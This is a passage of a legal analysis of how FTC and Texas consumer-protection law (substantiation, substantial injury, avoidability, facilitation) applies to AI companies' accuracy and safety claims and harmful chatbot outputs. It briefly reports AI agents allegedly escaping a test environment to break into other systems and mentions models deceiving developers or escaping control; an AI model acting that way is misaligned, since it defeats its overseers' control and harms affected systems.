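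The FTC's summary of the numbers was a little careless. Its announcement of the case gave 53% as the accuracy on general text, and an official said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". But accuracy also counts the human texts that a detector labels correctly. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% detection rate for AI text came from the same test, and half of the texts were human, the model must have labeled about 96% of the human texts correctly. A coin toss would have wrongly accused half of the human writers, which is a large difference for a student worried about a false accusation of cheating. The claim of 98% was still far from the truth, but a single accuracy figure can make a detector look worse than it is as well as better.

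### What Workado must have before it makes another claim

Workado paid nothing, but the final order of August 2025 governs its claims about AI detection for 20 years. Before making any claim about how well such a product works, the company must have evidence gathered objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. If experts in the field would expect scientific tests, the evidence must include them. It must also be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness", and Workado must have it whenever it makes or repeats the claim. The DoNotPay order, issued seven months earlier, didn't mention timeliness or repetition. These requirements could matter a great deal to a company that updates its AI model every few weeks, because last year's test may no longer describe the product on sale.

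The FTC also listed the records that Workado must keep about its tests. They include:

- the test data and where they came from
- the reasons for choosing the methods and measures
- any steps taken to keep training examples out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the way customers are expected to use the product
- statistical analyses, including tables that show each type of error separately

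Workado must also keep, for five years after it last makes a claim, any test, study or complaint that casts doubt on that claim. If a frontier developer accepted similar terms, it would have to preserve the internal results that contradicted its advertising, and the FTC could ask to see them.

Outsiders have much less access than the FTC to the evidence for Workado's claims. EPIC and another advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tool to independent testing. The agency declined, saying the order already required sufficient evidence, which might include independent tests. The FTC's earlier *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the order as issued contains no such duty. Workado's subscribers received an email about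 the settlement, but they still have to rely on the FTC to check the company's next performance figure. Each violation of the order may cost Workado up to $53,088.

### Pieces Technologies and the hallucination rate

The closest precedent for a generative model comes from Texas. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' charts and drafted clinical notes. At least four Texas hospitals received it, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. A mistake in a note could affect a patient's treatment, so a claim about the product's accuracy was also a claim about its safety.

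Pieces advertised how rarely its product hallucinated, or produced incorrect or misleading output. It put the rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the attorney general's investigation found these figures "likely inaccurate" and concluded that they might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Texas did not publish its own error rate, so it is unclear whether the advertised figures were wrong, or by how much. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive.

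Even so, a rate this low would be very hard to substantiate. If Pieces meant one severe error per 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries against the patients' records, and find no severe errors, to support the claim with 95% confidence. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. Software could do some of the checking, but it would make mistakes too, probably more often than once in 100,000 summaries. The reported rate also depends on the unit and on the definition of "severe". A company that counts errors per sentence will report a lower rate than one that counts them per summary, even if the two products are equally good, and a reviewer who reserves "severe" for errors likely to kill a patient will find fewer severe errors.

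To address this problem, the settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly and conspicuously what any advertised measure of its product's output means and how it calculated the figure. Holland & Knight (2024) saw this as a sign of stricter standards in Texas for marketing based on measured outputs. Pieces must also tell its customers about the product's known limitations and risks. Pieces paid no money. The agreement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a promise to the state that settles an investigation without a trial.

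These terms would also work well for a frontier developer's safety figures. If a company advertises that its model gives harmful answers in 0.1% of conversations, readers need to know who decided what was harmful, which conversations the company tested and how many. But Texas obtained the settlement without proving that Pieces's figure was false, and a developer with better records might have refused to sign.

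### Small companies and claims that anyone could check

Most of the defendants, including DoNotPay and Workado, were small. Cox Media Group and Evolv were larger but had far fewer resources than OpenAI or Google. All nine companies settled, and the largest payment was $1 million. The settlements therefore show what the FTC and Texas wanted and what the companies would accept, but no court ruled on the performance claims.

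The claims were also easy to check. Several were numerical, such as 98% accuracy, a 70% saving, or full compliance in 48 hours. Others concerned yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether a company had trained its software on millions of faces or could listen through a television. In the Workado case, evidence against the claim was already online. An enforcer with a small technical staff will prefer such cases, so its record of success may be a poor guide to how it would do with harder ones.

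The FTC continued to bring these cases after the change of administration. It approved the DoNotPay and Evolv complaints under a chair appointed by President Biden, and the Workado and Cox complaints under Ferguson, whom President Trump made chair. Ferguson had also voted for the earlier cases, but with a warning. Ferguson's *Concurring Statement* on DoNotPay (2024) described the case as holding generative AI companies to the honesty standards "that apply to every industry", and denied that Congress had given the FTC power to regulate AI as such. A case about a false safety claim fits easily within that view, but an order telling a developer how to train its models would be much harder to reconcile with it.

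### How far this reaches a frontier developer

A frontier developer's narrower safety claims look much like Workado's. Suppose a company tests a model as a chatbot and finds that it refuses nearly all dangerous requests. It then sells the same model as an agent that can browse the web, run code and spend the user's money, and advertises the chatbot's refusal rate. The tests were sound, but they are weak evidence of how safe the model is as an agent, which may come across malicious instructions on a website. Under the reasoning in Workado, the company would need to test the agent before it could advertise that rate for it.

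The same reasoning applies to businesses that build on another company's model. Workado relied on results published by the developers of the model it used, and DoNotPay used ChatGPT, but the FTC held each responsible for its own claims. A startup that sells a homework helper for children can't assume that the frontier developer's system card covers its product, because the startup's instructions to the model, filters and young users differ from the developer's test conditions.

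The comparison is weaker for the general claim that a model is safe. Every text that Workado's tool examined had a correct label, because either a person or a machine had written it. Safety has no equivalent set of correct labels. Reasonable experts may disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a question about drug doses, and about how many bad answers in a million are acceptable. An enforcer would do better to test the specific promises that consumers understand "safe" to include, such as that the chatbot will not encourage self-harm, but it might then have to prove that consumers understand the word that way.

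A frontier developer would also have far more evidence to offer than DoNotPay, which had hardly tested its legal features. Large AI companies run extensive tests and publish many of the results, so a dispute would be about whether the tests were good enough. In its orders, the FTC judges this by standards "generally accepted in the relevant fields", which works well for measuring the accuracy of a text detector. But researchers have not agreed on a standard for some of the most serious risks, such as a model that deceives its developers. A company could argue that it had done as much as anyone in the field. The FTC could reply that if nobody knows how to test for a risk, the company has no reasonable basis for telling the public that the risk is under control. The FTC's argument seems stronger, because the company can always make a more modest claim, but no court has had to choose between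 the two.

All these cases depend on something the company said or implied, so they offer little help against a developer that releases a dangerous model and promises nothing. An accurate description also does not make a harmful product lawful. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports that the FTC maintained Active Listening would have broken the law even if it had worked as advertised, because people had not properly agreed to have their conversations recorded.

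## Substantial injury and harmful outputs

The FTC can act against a company that made no promises if it can show that the company's practice was unfair. Section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018) allows this only where the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The first requirement raises hard questions about chatbots, because a bad answer is not in itself an injury.

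### How a fight over sugary food narrowed the law

In 1964, while writing a rule on cigarette advertising, the FTC said that it decided whether a practice was unfair by considering whether it injured consumers, violated public policy, or was unethical. The Supreme Court quoted these criteria with apparent approval in a 1972 case about trading stamps. An FTC official said in a 2003 speech that the agency had misused its power over unfair practices in the 1970s to legislate against whatever it thought violated public policy.

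The best-known example came in 1978, when the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods during children's programs. The Washington Post's editorial board said the plan would make the agency "a great national nanny" (Techdirt, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, 2026). In May 1980 Congress barred the FTC from spending money on new rules against advertising it considered unfair. The ban covered fiscal years 1980 to 1982, and Congress later extended it to 1983, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

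Two senators then asked the FTC whether it should keep any power over advertising that was unfair but not deceptive. The agency replied in December 1980 with a policy statement that made consumer injury the main test. It dropped unethical conduct as a separate ground, noting that it had never relied on that alone. It kept public policy mainly as evidence of injury, but reserved the right to rely on a very clear policy by itself. It had relied on policy alone against a mail-order firm that sued its customers in courts too far away to reach easily.

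In 1994 Congress wrote the injury test into the FTC Act. Public policy may now support a finding of unfairness but may not be its primary basis. Growing criticism of the FTC's liberal use of its power prompted the amendment, according to *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava Inc*, a 2023 ruling about a data broker from the US District Court for the District of Idaho. An enforcer who thinks a chatbot's answers are distasteful or bad for the country therefore has no unfairness case unless the answers injure consumers.

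### What counts as substantial

The 1980 statement excludes "trivial or merely speculative" harms. Most cases involve financial harm. In one, a company's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers bought parts or services. The FTC also regards a small harm to a large number of people as substantial. If an AI shopping agent overpaid by 40 cents on each of ten million purchases, hardly any customer would complain, but the FTC could act because customers would lose $4 million in total.

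A danger to health or safety can also qualify as substantial injury. In 1973 the FTC settled with Philip Morris, which had distributed free razor blades in a way that let small children get them. The agency may decline to act, however, if another regulator has primary responsibility for the danger.

Emotional harm, such as offense at an advertisement that conflicts with a viewer's tastes or beliefs, ordinarily does not count as substantial injury. The FTC left room for an exception in extreme cases with clear proof of tangible injury, and pointed to a statute that bans debt collectors from making harassing late-night calls. Excluding emotional harm stops the agency from policing taste, but the rule is poorly suited to products that hold intimate conversations. A user has no case over a chatbot's insult, but might have one after being unable to sleep or work for weeks because an AI companion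 became abusive, particularly if medical records supported the claim.

### The tractors that sprayed fuel

The best precedent for a rare but severe model failure is *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), an FTC case about gasoline tractors whose fuel tank sat just above and behind the engine. The engine's heat could bring the fuel to its boiling point, which starts at about 95 degrees Fahrenheit, and pressure then built up in the tank. If the driver loosened the cap, the fuel could boil all at once and shoot out. In one of the company's tests, the jet rose twenty feet and the tank lost seven gallons. Fuel could fall back on the driver, and a spark or hot exhaust could ignite it.

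International Harvester had made about 1.3 million of these tractors since 1939. The FTC had evidence of more than 90 such incidents, which it called fuel geysering. Twelve of them caused significant burns, a rate of less than 0.001% of the tractors over more than forty years. One of the burn victims died, and two more deaths may have had the same cause.

International Harvester learned of the problem in 1955 and of the first injury in 1957. In 1958 it described the hazard in a bulletin to dealers, who generally did not pass such bulletins on to customers. From 1963 it told drivers in the manuals for new tractors not to remove the cap while the engine was hot or running, but did not mention geysering. It repeated the advice on a decal in 1976, but it built only 980 more gasoline tractors after 1975, and few older tractors received the decal. In 1980 the company finally wrote to some 630,000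 customers, explained the danger and offered them a free cap that prevented it. The program cost about $2.8 million.

An administrative law judge found the company's earlier silence both deceptive and unfair, but the Commission upheld only the finding of unfairness. It reasoned that a company selling a product implies that the product is reasonably safe, but not that it is free of every hazard. The tractors met that standard because there were so few accidents. The company had otherwise said nothing on the subject, and the Commission declined to treat complete silence as deceptive. Buyers may hold mistaken beliefs about almost anything, and sellers who had to correct them all would have to fill their advertisements with disclaimers.

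The same twelve accidents were enough for a finding of unfairness. The Commission considered the severity of the injuries, which left some victims with severe disfigurement, limited mobility or lasting psychological harm. It noted that it had previously acted over fewer and less severe injuries. Drivers could not reasonably avoid a danger they did not know about, even with an instruction in the manual to leave the cap alone, and a proper warning would have cost little compared with the injuries. The Commission nevertheless issued no order, because the company had already warned its customers and the industry had switched to diesel.

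One commissioner objected to using the accident rate to decide whether the company's silence was deceptive. Every driver faced the danger each time they used the tractor, and the company knew it. Even with 130 victims, the rate would have been only 0.01%, so the majority might have reached the same result. The majority replied that forty years of accident data were the best available measure of risk, and that a usable rule needed some measure of the danger's probability.

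AI developers also tend to describe failures as rates, which can make a severe problem look negligible. Under this decision, a low rate helps a developer answer the charge that it falsely implied its model was safe. It does not prevent a finding of substantial injury, because the Commission judged injury by how many people were hurt and how badly. A developer may likewise learn of a rare failure from users' reports and its own tests, then respond only with a general notice that the model can make mistakes. Like the manual that did not mention geysering, that notice omits the specific danger, such as that the model sometimes miscalculates insulin doses for people with diabetes.

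The decision more clearly supports a duty to warn than a duty to withdraw or redesign a model. The FTC had alleged only that the company failed to disclose the danger, not that the tractor's fuel tank was defective.

### One dangerous reply in ten million

Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous reply in every ten million conversations and holds a billion conversations a day. Both figures are invented. The company could truthfully report that 99.99999% of conversations are free of dangerous replies, yet the chatbot would give 100 of them a day, or 36,500 a year. The number of injuries would depend on how often a dangerous reply leads to one.

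| Share of dangerous replies that lead to a serious injury | Serious injuries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 365 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 37 a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 a year |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 every three years |

The law does not set a minimum number of injuries. Even the scenario in the last row would produce about fifteen serious injuries in forty years, slightly more than the twelve accidents in the tractor case. An enforcer who could prove four deaths or permanent injuries a year would probably satisfy the first part of the test. A company might prefer to compare the injuries with the number of conversations. International Harvester made a similar comparison, calculating that geysering happened once in 500 million hours of tractor use, but the FTC still found that it had acted unfairly.

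Proving the injuries would be harder than counting the replies. When a farmer is burned and covered in gasoline, there is little doubt about the cause, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice may have been ill or suicidal already. An extra 37 injuries a year would also be too few to show up in national health statistics. The enforcer would therefore have to investigate individual cases, as the FTC did with the tractors. The best evidence would be a saved conversation in which the chatbot recommended something specific, along with proof that the user did it soon afterward and suffered the expected harm. A conversation that only touched on the same subject weeks earlier would prove very little.

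Testing before release would probably not reveal a failure this rare. The company would have to run about 30 million test conversations without a dangerous reply to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in ten million. The first good evidence would more likely come from complaints, so it matters how the company records and investigates them. The FTC thought poor record-keeping had probably hidden some tractor incidents too.

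### Privacy, emotion and the meaning of "likely"

Many harms from AI outputs are neither physical nor financial, and some have not happened yet. A federal judge considered both problems in the FTC's case against the data broker Kochava. The agency sued in 2022 over Kochava's sale of records that showed each mobile phone's location roughly every fifteen minutes, along with a code identifying the device. Using a free sample, the FTC identified a phone that had been at a women's reproductive health clinic and found the home where it was kept overnight.

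The FTC argued that buyers could use the data to harass or discriminate against people, and that the loss of privacy was itself an injury. In 2023 the US District Court for the District of Idaho accepted both theories in principle but dismissed the complaint. The complaint alleged only that harassment and discrimination were possible. The judge listed nineteen phrases such as "could be used" and "it is possible", and pointed out that the statute requires an injury to be likely. The judge also thought the intrusion on privacy was too mild, because buyers had to infer the private facts, a bystander could have seen the same movements in the street, and the FTC had not estimated how many people were affected.

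The agency tried again with more facts, describing people harmed through similar data and alleging that Kochava also sold detailed profiles of more than 300 million people, which could include their names, ethnicity and political associations. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc* (2024), the judge allowed this complaint to proceed. None of the examples involved Kochava's own data, but harm from similar data supported the claim that Kochava's sales were likely to cause harm. An enforcer might therefore use injuries linked to one company's chatbot as evidence against another company, if their chatbots behave alike.

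Kochava next argued that the statute covers only tangible injuries, citing Douglas Meal's *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act*, a law review article critical of the earlier rulings. The company relied on a statement in a 1993 Senate report that emotional and other subjective harm alone should not make an injury unfair. The judge disagreed in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc* (2025), because an injury can be intangible without being subjective. For example, whether a company has sold someone's medical history does not depend on how that person feels about it.

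The case never reached trial. Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026) reported a proposed settlement in May under which the company would need people's consent to sell data about sensitive locations. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation called the outcome a victory for the FTC but overstated the court's ruling by saying that it had found a substantial injury. The judge decided only that the FTC's allegations, if true, could plausibly amount to one.

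It is still uncertain how likely an injury must be for a practice to be unfair. Inside Privacy reports that in its 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, the FTC held that even a small chance of injury can be enough if the injury would be severe. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the agency relied partly on the low accident rate in the tractor case. A federal appeals court set the LabMD order aside on other grounds, so the FTC's reading has limited authority. According to JD Supra, the FTC also judged the risk at the time of the practice, not by what happened later. On that view, a developer that releases a model after alarming test results cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody has been hurt yet.

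The FTC applied a stricter standard when it reconsidered its case against Rytr, whose generative AI writing tool could draft customer reviews. Some users had produced hundreds or even thousands of reviews, and the company reached a settlement with the FTC in 2024. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* canceled that settlement because the agency's complaint had not shown that the tool caused substantial injury or was likely to. The complaint did not even allege that anyone had published a false review. By the same standard, an enforcer with a collection of alarming chatbot replies would also have to show whom the replies had hurt, or why they were likely to hurt someone.

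### From self-harm to deepfakes

Self-harm encouraged by a chatbot is the clearest case of substantial injury. Death and serious physical injury qualify on any reading of the statute, even if few users are harmed. The dispute would be about causation, because many users who discuss suicide with a chatbot were already in danger. A company would have a strong defense if the chatbot had urged the user to seek help and the user had ignored the advice, but a much weaker one if the chatbot had supplied a method or discouraged the user from telling anyone.

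Bad medical advice is harder to judge from the output alone. A wrong account of how aspirin works is usually harmless, but a tenfold error in a child's dose can kill. Delaying care can be just as dangerous, for instance if a patient with chest pain reads that it is indigestion and stays home. A list of wrong answers does not show that anyone believed them, so an enforcer would need examples of patients who acted on the advice, or a study of how people respond to it.

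Reinforced delusions come closer to the emotional harm that the law usually excludes. Distress alone would probably not qualify, but a psychotic episode is an illness. A hospital stay, a lost job and savings spent on an imaginary invention are concrete losses. The tractor decision offers some support because it counted lasting psychological harm, though only in people who also had burns.

It may be impossible to establish the cause of a delusion from one conversation, so an experiment could help. Suppose a company randomly gives 100,000 users a new version of its chatbot that questions delusional claims, while another 100,000 keep the old, more agreeable one. Over the next year, 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second enter psychiatric care. If the versions were equally safe, a difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. The result would be fair evidence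 that the old version had caused harm, although nobody could say which patients would otherwise have stayed well. An enforcer seeking an order to change the chatbot would not need to identify those patients, but a patient seeking damages would have to prove that the chatbot had contributed to their own illness.

False statements about a person can also injure without causing physical or financial harm. The Idaho court defined an injury as the invasion of a legally protected interest, and defamation law has long protected reputation. The severity would depend on who saw the statement. An invented criminal record would do little harm if one curious user read it and forgot it, but it could end someone's career if employers used the chatbot to check job applicants.

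The victim of a false statement may never have used the chatbot, so a company could argue that the victim is not a "consumer." The Kochava case suggests otherwise, because the court treated the people in Kochava's database as consumers even though, according to the FTC, they had never heard of the company. But those people had used the phones and apps that produced the data, and someone named in a chatbot's answer may have no such connection.

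A person depicted in a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image or video, faces the same difficulty but has stronger evidence of injury. The image can lead to harassment, extortion or the loss of a job. Even without these consequences, it violates the person's privacy and dignity in a way that others can recognize, so the harm is not merely subjective. The number of victims also matters, so the case would be much stronger against a system that produces thousands of such images a day than against one that a determined user had tricked once. A user's request for the image affects who is to blame but does not reduce the injury.

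The judge's reasons for dismissing the first Kochava complaint help in assessing other losses of privacy. If a chatbot reveals one user's conversation about an illness to another user, it discloses an obviously private fact that no bystander could have observed. That would be a serious injury even if nobody misused the information. The FTC took the same view of leaked medical data in LabMD, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Repeating an address from a public register would do less harm. An AI agent that collects scattered public facts about a private person falls between the two. In the 2024 ruling, the judge contrasted comprehensive profiles with "bits and pieces" of data that anyone could lawfully find, which suggests that putting the pieces together can itself injure people.

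### Catastrophes that have not happened

Some developers warn that future models could help terrorists make biological weapons or could escape human control. A disaster of this kind would be a substantial injury, but it is unclear whether an enforcer could show that a particular company's conduct was likely to cause one.

The FTC explained in the tractor case that it will rely on "the most probative indirect evidence that is available" where it has no experience of a problem. For an AI model, that evidence could include tests of its ability to assist with weapons, records of near misses and the company's own estimates of the risk. If California's account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is right, the incident is good evidence that OpenAI's agents could leave a test environment and break into other systems, but weak evidence that such agents would kill people.

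The FTC's reasoning in LabMD would allow a very severe harm to make up for a low probability, but someone still has to estimate that probability. If a disaster that would kill 100,000 people has a one in 50,000 chance of happening each year, the average toll is two deaths a year, which might well be substantial. If the chance is one in 50 million, the average is one death in 500 years. Twenty years without a disaster would be almost equally likely in both cases, so an enforcer could not tell from experience which estimate was closer. It could then reach almost any conclusion by choosing an expert whose estimate supported it.

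Courts would probably resist a complaint about catastrophic risk. The first Kochava complaint failed because the FTC had not indicated how likely the alleged harms were, and this one could easily have the same defect. The FTC might also leave the question to others. It once refused to require fuller disclosure about aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more expertise were studying the safety of fluorocarbons. An enforcer worried about catastrophic risk would have a better chance with smaller injuries that might come first, such as an AI agent's theft of data from a company's customers.

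### Should the test be broad or narrow?

Supporters of a broad reading argue that the word "likely" allows the FTC to prevent injuries as well as respond to them. Prevention matters more for AI than it did for tractors, because International Harvester sold its machines over several decades, while a developer can send a faulty update to hundreds of millions of users in a day. A broad reading also suits a law that Congress deliberately left open to new practices. If only physical and financial harms counted, the FTC could do nothing about a system that exposed millions of private conversations until somebody lost money or was attacked.

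Critics fear that such a test would have no limit. While LabMD's case was pending, the think tank TechFreedom argued that no security system is invulnerable, so the FTC could accuse any company that collects data, and its choice of targets would be political. The objection also applies to AI, because no developer can eliminate dangerous replies. Techdirt draws a similar lesson from the dispute over children's advertising and warns that the FTC is again overreaching by trying to control what chatbots say.

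The critics are right that scale makes the first part of the test easier to meet. A company with a billion conversations a day will injure some people even if its model is safer than every competitor's. But those conversations also bring benefits, which the law weighs separately, so a finding of substantial injury does not by itself make the company liable. A court could still keep the first part meaningful by requiring the enforcer to identify a concrete harm and support its likelihood with evidence from the product or a similar one. The tractor case and the second Kochava complaint would meet that standard, but the first Kochava complaint, the case against Rytr, and most current claims about catastrophic risk would not.

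## Avoidable harm, benefits and harm done by users

A practice that causes substantial injury is not unfair if consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury or if the practice's benefits outweigh it. AI companies can argue both points, since they warn users that answers may be wrong and many people find their products useful. When a user deliberately uses a model to harm someone else, the company can also blame the user.

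### What the injured person could have done

In its 1980 statement, the FTC said it ordinarily expected consumers to compare products and avoid the bad ones. It would act only when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to their free choice. It added that people can in some sense avoid any injury, for example by hiring experts to test everything they buy, but that few could afford to. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not expect its users to have a doctor check every medical answer.

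An adult who ignored a warning has a weaker complaint. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, it wrongly answers yes, and he ends up in the hospital. The company could point to a line under the text box that said the chatbot can make mistakes. In the tractor case, the FTC (1984) rejected a similar defense based on the manuals, because drivers had ordinary reasons to open the fuel cap and did not know why they shouldn't. High pressure in the tank could make the engine sputter as if it were out of fuel, so they stopped to look. One farmer loosened the cap several times a day to stop the hissing, and only a puff of air came out each time.

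Chatbot users can learn the same false lesson from hundreds of good answers. A warning beside the answer would carry more weight than the general notice if it named the danger and told the man to ask a pharmacist first. If he read the warning and took both medicines anyway, the FTC would probably lose.

When a young child is involved, the dispute is usually about what the parents knew and could do. In 2014 the FTC settled with Apple over children's in-app purchases. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces $32.5M Settlement with Apple Inc*, when a parent entered a password to download certain apps, a child could then buy things for fifteen minutes without it. Kelley Drye's *In-App Purchases* quotes two commissioners who wrote that tens of thousands of parents had incurred charges they "could not have readily avoided". These parents had typed the password, but many didn't know what else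 it authorized. Similarly, a parent who allows a chatbot for homework may not know that it will discuss extreme diets.

If the company explained that risk and offered a lock that worked, a parent who left the lock off would have a weak complaint. The child's position is less clear, because the statutory test is whether "consumers themselves" could have avoided the injury, and a ten-year-old did not choose the settings. The FTC has sometimes acted even where parents could have intervened. In a 1977 settlement, it barred Uncle Ben's from running television advertisements that showed a child cooking without an adult, because other children might copy what they saw.

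In its 1980 statement, the FTC said it had banned advertisements for fraudulent cancer cures outright, partly because seriously ill patients were so susceptible that fuller disclosure might not protect them. A suicidal chatbot user may likewise be unable to act on a warning or to close a conversation that is making things worse. But the FTC said it would use this reasoning only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. A company does not coerce people merely by serving customers who are unwell. An enforcer would have a better case if the company had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, knew that this kept distressed users talking, and did not change it.

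People who never used a product have the strongest claim that they could not have avoided its harm. In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.*, Judge McKeown (2010) considered Qchex, a website that fraudsters used to draw checks on the bank accounts of strangers who had no dealings with the site. The court rejected Qchex's argument that the account holders could have recovered their money from their banks, because some probably never noticed the withdrawals, and others spent time and money getting reimbursed and could not use their funds in the meantime. A person whose face appears in a fake sexual image is in a similar position, because getting a website to remove the image does not undo the harm already done.

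### What the benefits are benefits of

A court weighing benefits against injury must first decide which benefits count. It can compare everything people gain from a chatbot with all the harm they suffer from it, or it can take one missing safeguard and compare the injuries that safeguard would have prevented with its drawbacks, including the useful answers it would have wrongly blocked.

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Ten million people use a chatbot that is worth $50 a year to each of them, or $500 million in total. In long conversations about suicide, it sometimes encourages the user to attempt it, leading to 40 deaths or serious injuries a year. If each counts as a loss of $5 million, the harm is $200 million. A filter would prevent 30 of the 40 and cost $6 million a year to run. It would also block some harmless questions, at a cost to users of $5 each.

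| Practice the enforcer challenges | Injury it causes | Benefits of the practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering the chatbot at all | $200 million | $500 million | Not unfair |
| Omitting the filter, if it would wrongly refuse 2 million questions a year | $150 million | $16 million | Unfair |
| Omitting the filter, if it would wrongly refuse 40 million questions a year | $150 million | $206 million | Not unfair |

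The company wins if the court weighs the benefits and harms of the whole chatbot, but loses if the court weighs only those of leaving out the filter and the filter is accurate. The filter would do more harm than good if it wrongly refused more than 28.8 million questions, which is about 3% of the total if each user asks 100 a year. Some wrong refusals could also injure people, for instance if a child has swallowed pills and the parent can't find out how dangerous they are. A company that wants to defend leaving out a safeguard therefore needs to have measured how often the safeguard would refuse legitimate questions.

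The FTC does not put exact prices on lives. In the tractor case, it gave consumers the benefit of the doubt in close cases but said it would not impose millions of dollars in costs to prevent "a bruised elbow". It also weighed the missing warning by itself and did not ask whether farmers were better off with tractors, though they surely were.

The Apple case split the commissioners over a similar issue. Ramirez and Brill (2014) argued in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* that the unfair practice was Apple's failure to get informed consent for the children's purchases. They did not object to the fifteen-minute window, which saved customers from retyping their passwords. Commissioner Joshua Wright, who cast the only vote against the settlement, replied that the benefits of "the same practice" considerably outweighed the harm. In a later speech, published on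 the FTC's website, he said the agency had not adequately weighed the costs and benefits of Apple's decisions. According to the FTC, Apple had to refund at least $32.5 million, but no court decided which side was right.

Weighing the missing safeguard rather than the whole product fits the statute better, because the benefits that count are those of the challenged "act or practice". Otherwise a company with a very useful product could leave out almost any inexpensive protection. But after an injury, an enforcer can nearly always think of a safeguard that would have prevented it, and may overlook how that safeguard would have affected millions of harmless conversations. The FTC's 1980 statement helps guard against this mistake, because in it the agency promised to consider the burdens of its proposed remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate. An enforcer should have to justify the specific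 remedy it seeks, such as a filter, and weigh the whole product if it wants that product taken off the market.

The availability of other products also matters, but differently for benefits and harms. In the Qchex case, the FTC's expert testified that large banks offered the same services more cheaply and securely, so consumers would lose little without the site. Wrongly refusing a question likewise does less harm if another chatbot will answer it. But Qchex could not excuse the injuries by arguing that the victims would have lost money to another fraud. An AI company would probably also fail if it argued that a dangerous answer was available elsewhere.

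### A website that created checks for strangers

Qchex operated from 2000 to 2006. To open an account, a user supplied a name, an email address and bank account details. The user then entered a payee and an amount, and Qchex created a check that was valid without a signature. It either emailed the check for the payee to print or had a related company print and mail it. For years, nobody verified that the bank account belonged to the user.

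Qchex eventually froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all the checks drawn through the site. Hundreds of letters and thousands of calls came in from consumers, banks and police. The victims included Goldman Sachs and the FTC.

The company did have safeguards. It blocked some internet addresses and printed on each check a warning that it could not confirm the payer's authorization. In 2005 it began depositing a few cents in a new user's bank account and asking the user to report the amount. But a user who verified one account could draw on others, and the verification system didn't cover emailed checks. The system ended after about a year, when the payment processor canceled its contract with the company.

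Qchex argued that only its users created the checks, since nothing happened until they typed something in. The court replied that, by that logic, a publishing house does not create books because it needs an author. Several parties can cause the same injury, and the court held that a company can violate Section 5 if its practices "facilitate, or contribute to" other people's schemes and the injury was a predictable consequence. The FTC did not have to prove that Qchex actually knew of the harm, although the evidence of notice was overwhelming. Qchex's president testified that the company had expected fraudulent use from the beginning.

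The court stressed that it was punishing Qchex for its own practice of creating and delivering checks without proper verification, which injured people, and not for aiding and abetting, or helping someone else break the law. This theory is usually called unfair facilitation. The same court, the Ninth Circuit, applied it again in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells* to a payment processor that ignored fraud reports while customers reversed charges at 10 to 20 times the permitted rates.

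Generative AI fits the publishing comparison well, because a model composes the text or image that a user requests. A chatbot company would struggle to argue that the user alone created a fraudulent letter. It could more plausibly argue that such fraud was rare, that it had no warning, or that its safeguards were reasonable. The court's order let Qchex's owners create checks again if they followed set verification procedures, so the case also supports requiring a safeguard instead of a shutdown.

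The FTC also has an older theory, called means and instrumentalities, for tools of deception. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces it to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold clothing falsely labeled as wool. Retailers knew the labels were false but shoppers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible for giving retailers the means to deceive shoppers. The FTC later used the theory against makers of punch boards, which shops used for illegal lotteries, and against promoters of pyramid schemes who wrote false sales pitches for recruits to repeat. The theory applies only where the end result is deception, whereas unfair facilitation can cover theft, harassment and other injuries.

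### How Rytr wrote reviews

Rytr, the AI writing company whose settlement the FTC later canceled, sold a tool with 43 functions for writing text such as emails and story plots. In April 2021 it added one for testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed a few words and received up to three drafts. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner, saying that the dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. A subscriber could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month.

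Twenty-four Rytr subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One customer generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another generated 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of providing the means and instrumentalities for deception and of an unfair practice. It alleged that the review function had "no or de minimis" legitimate use.

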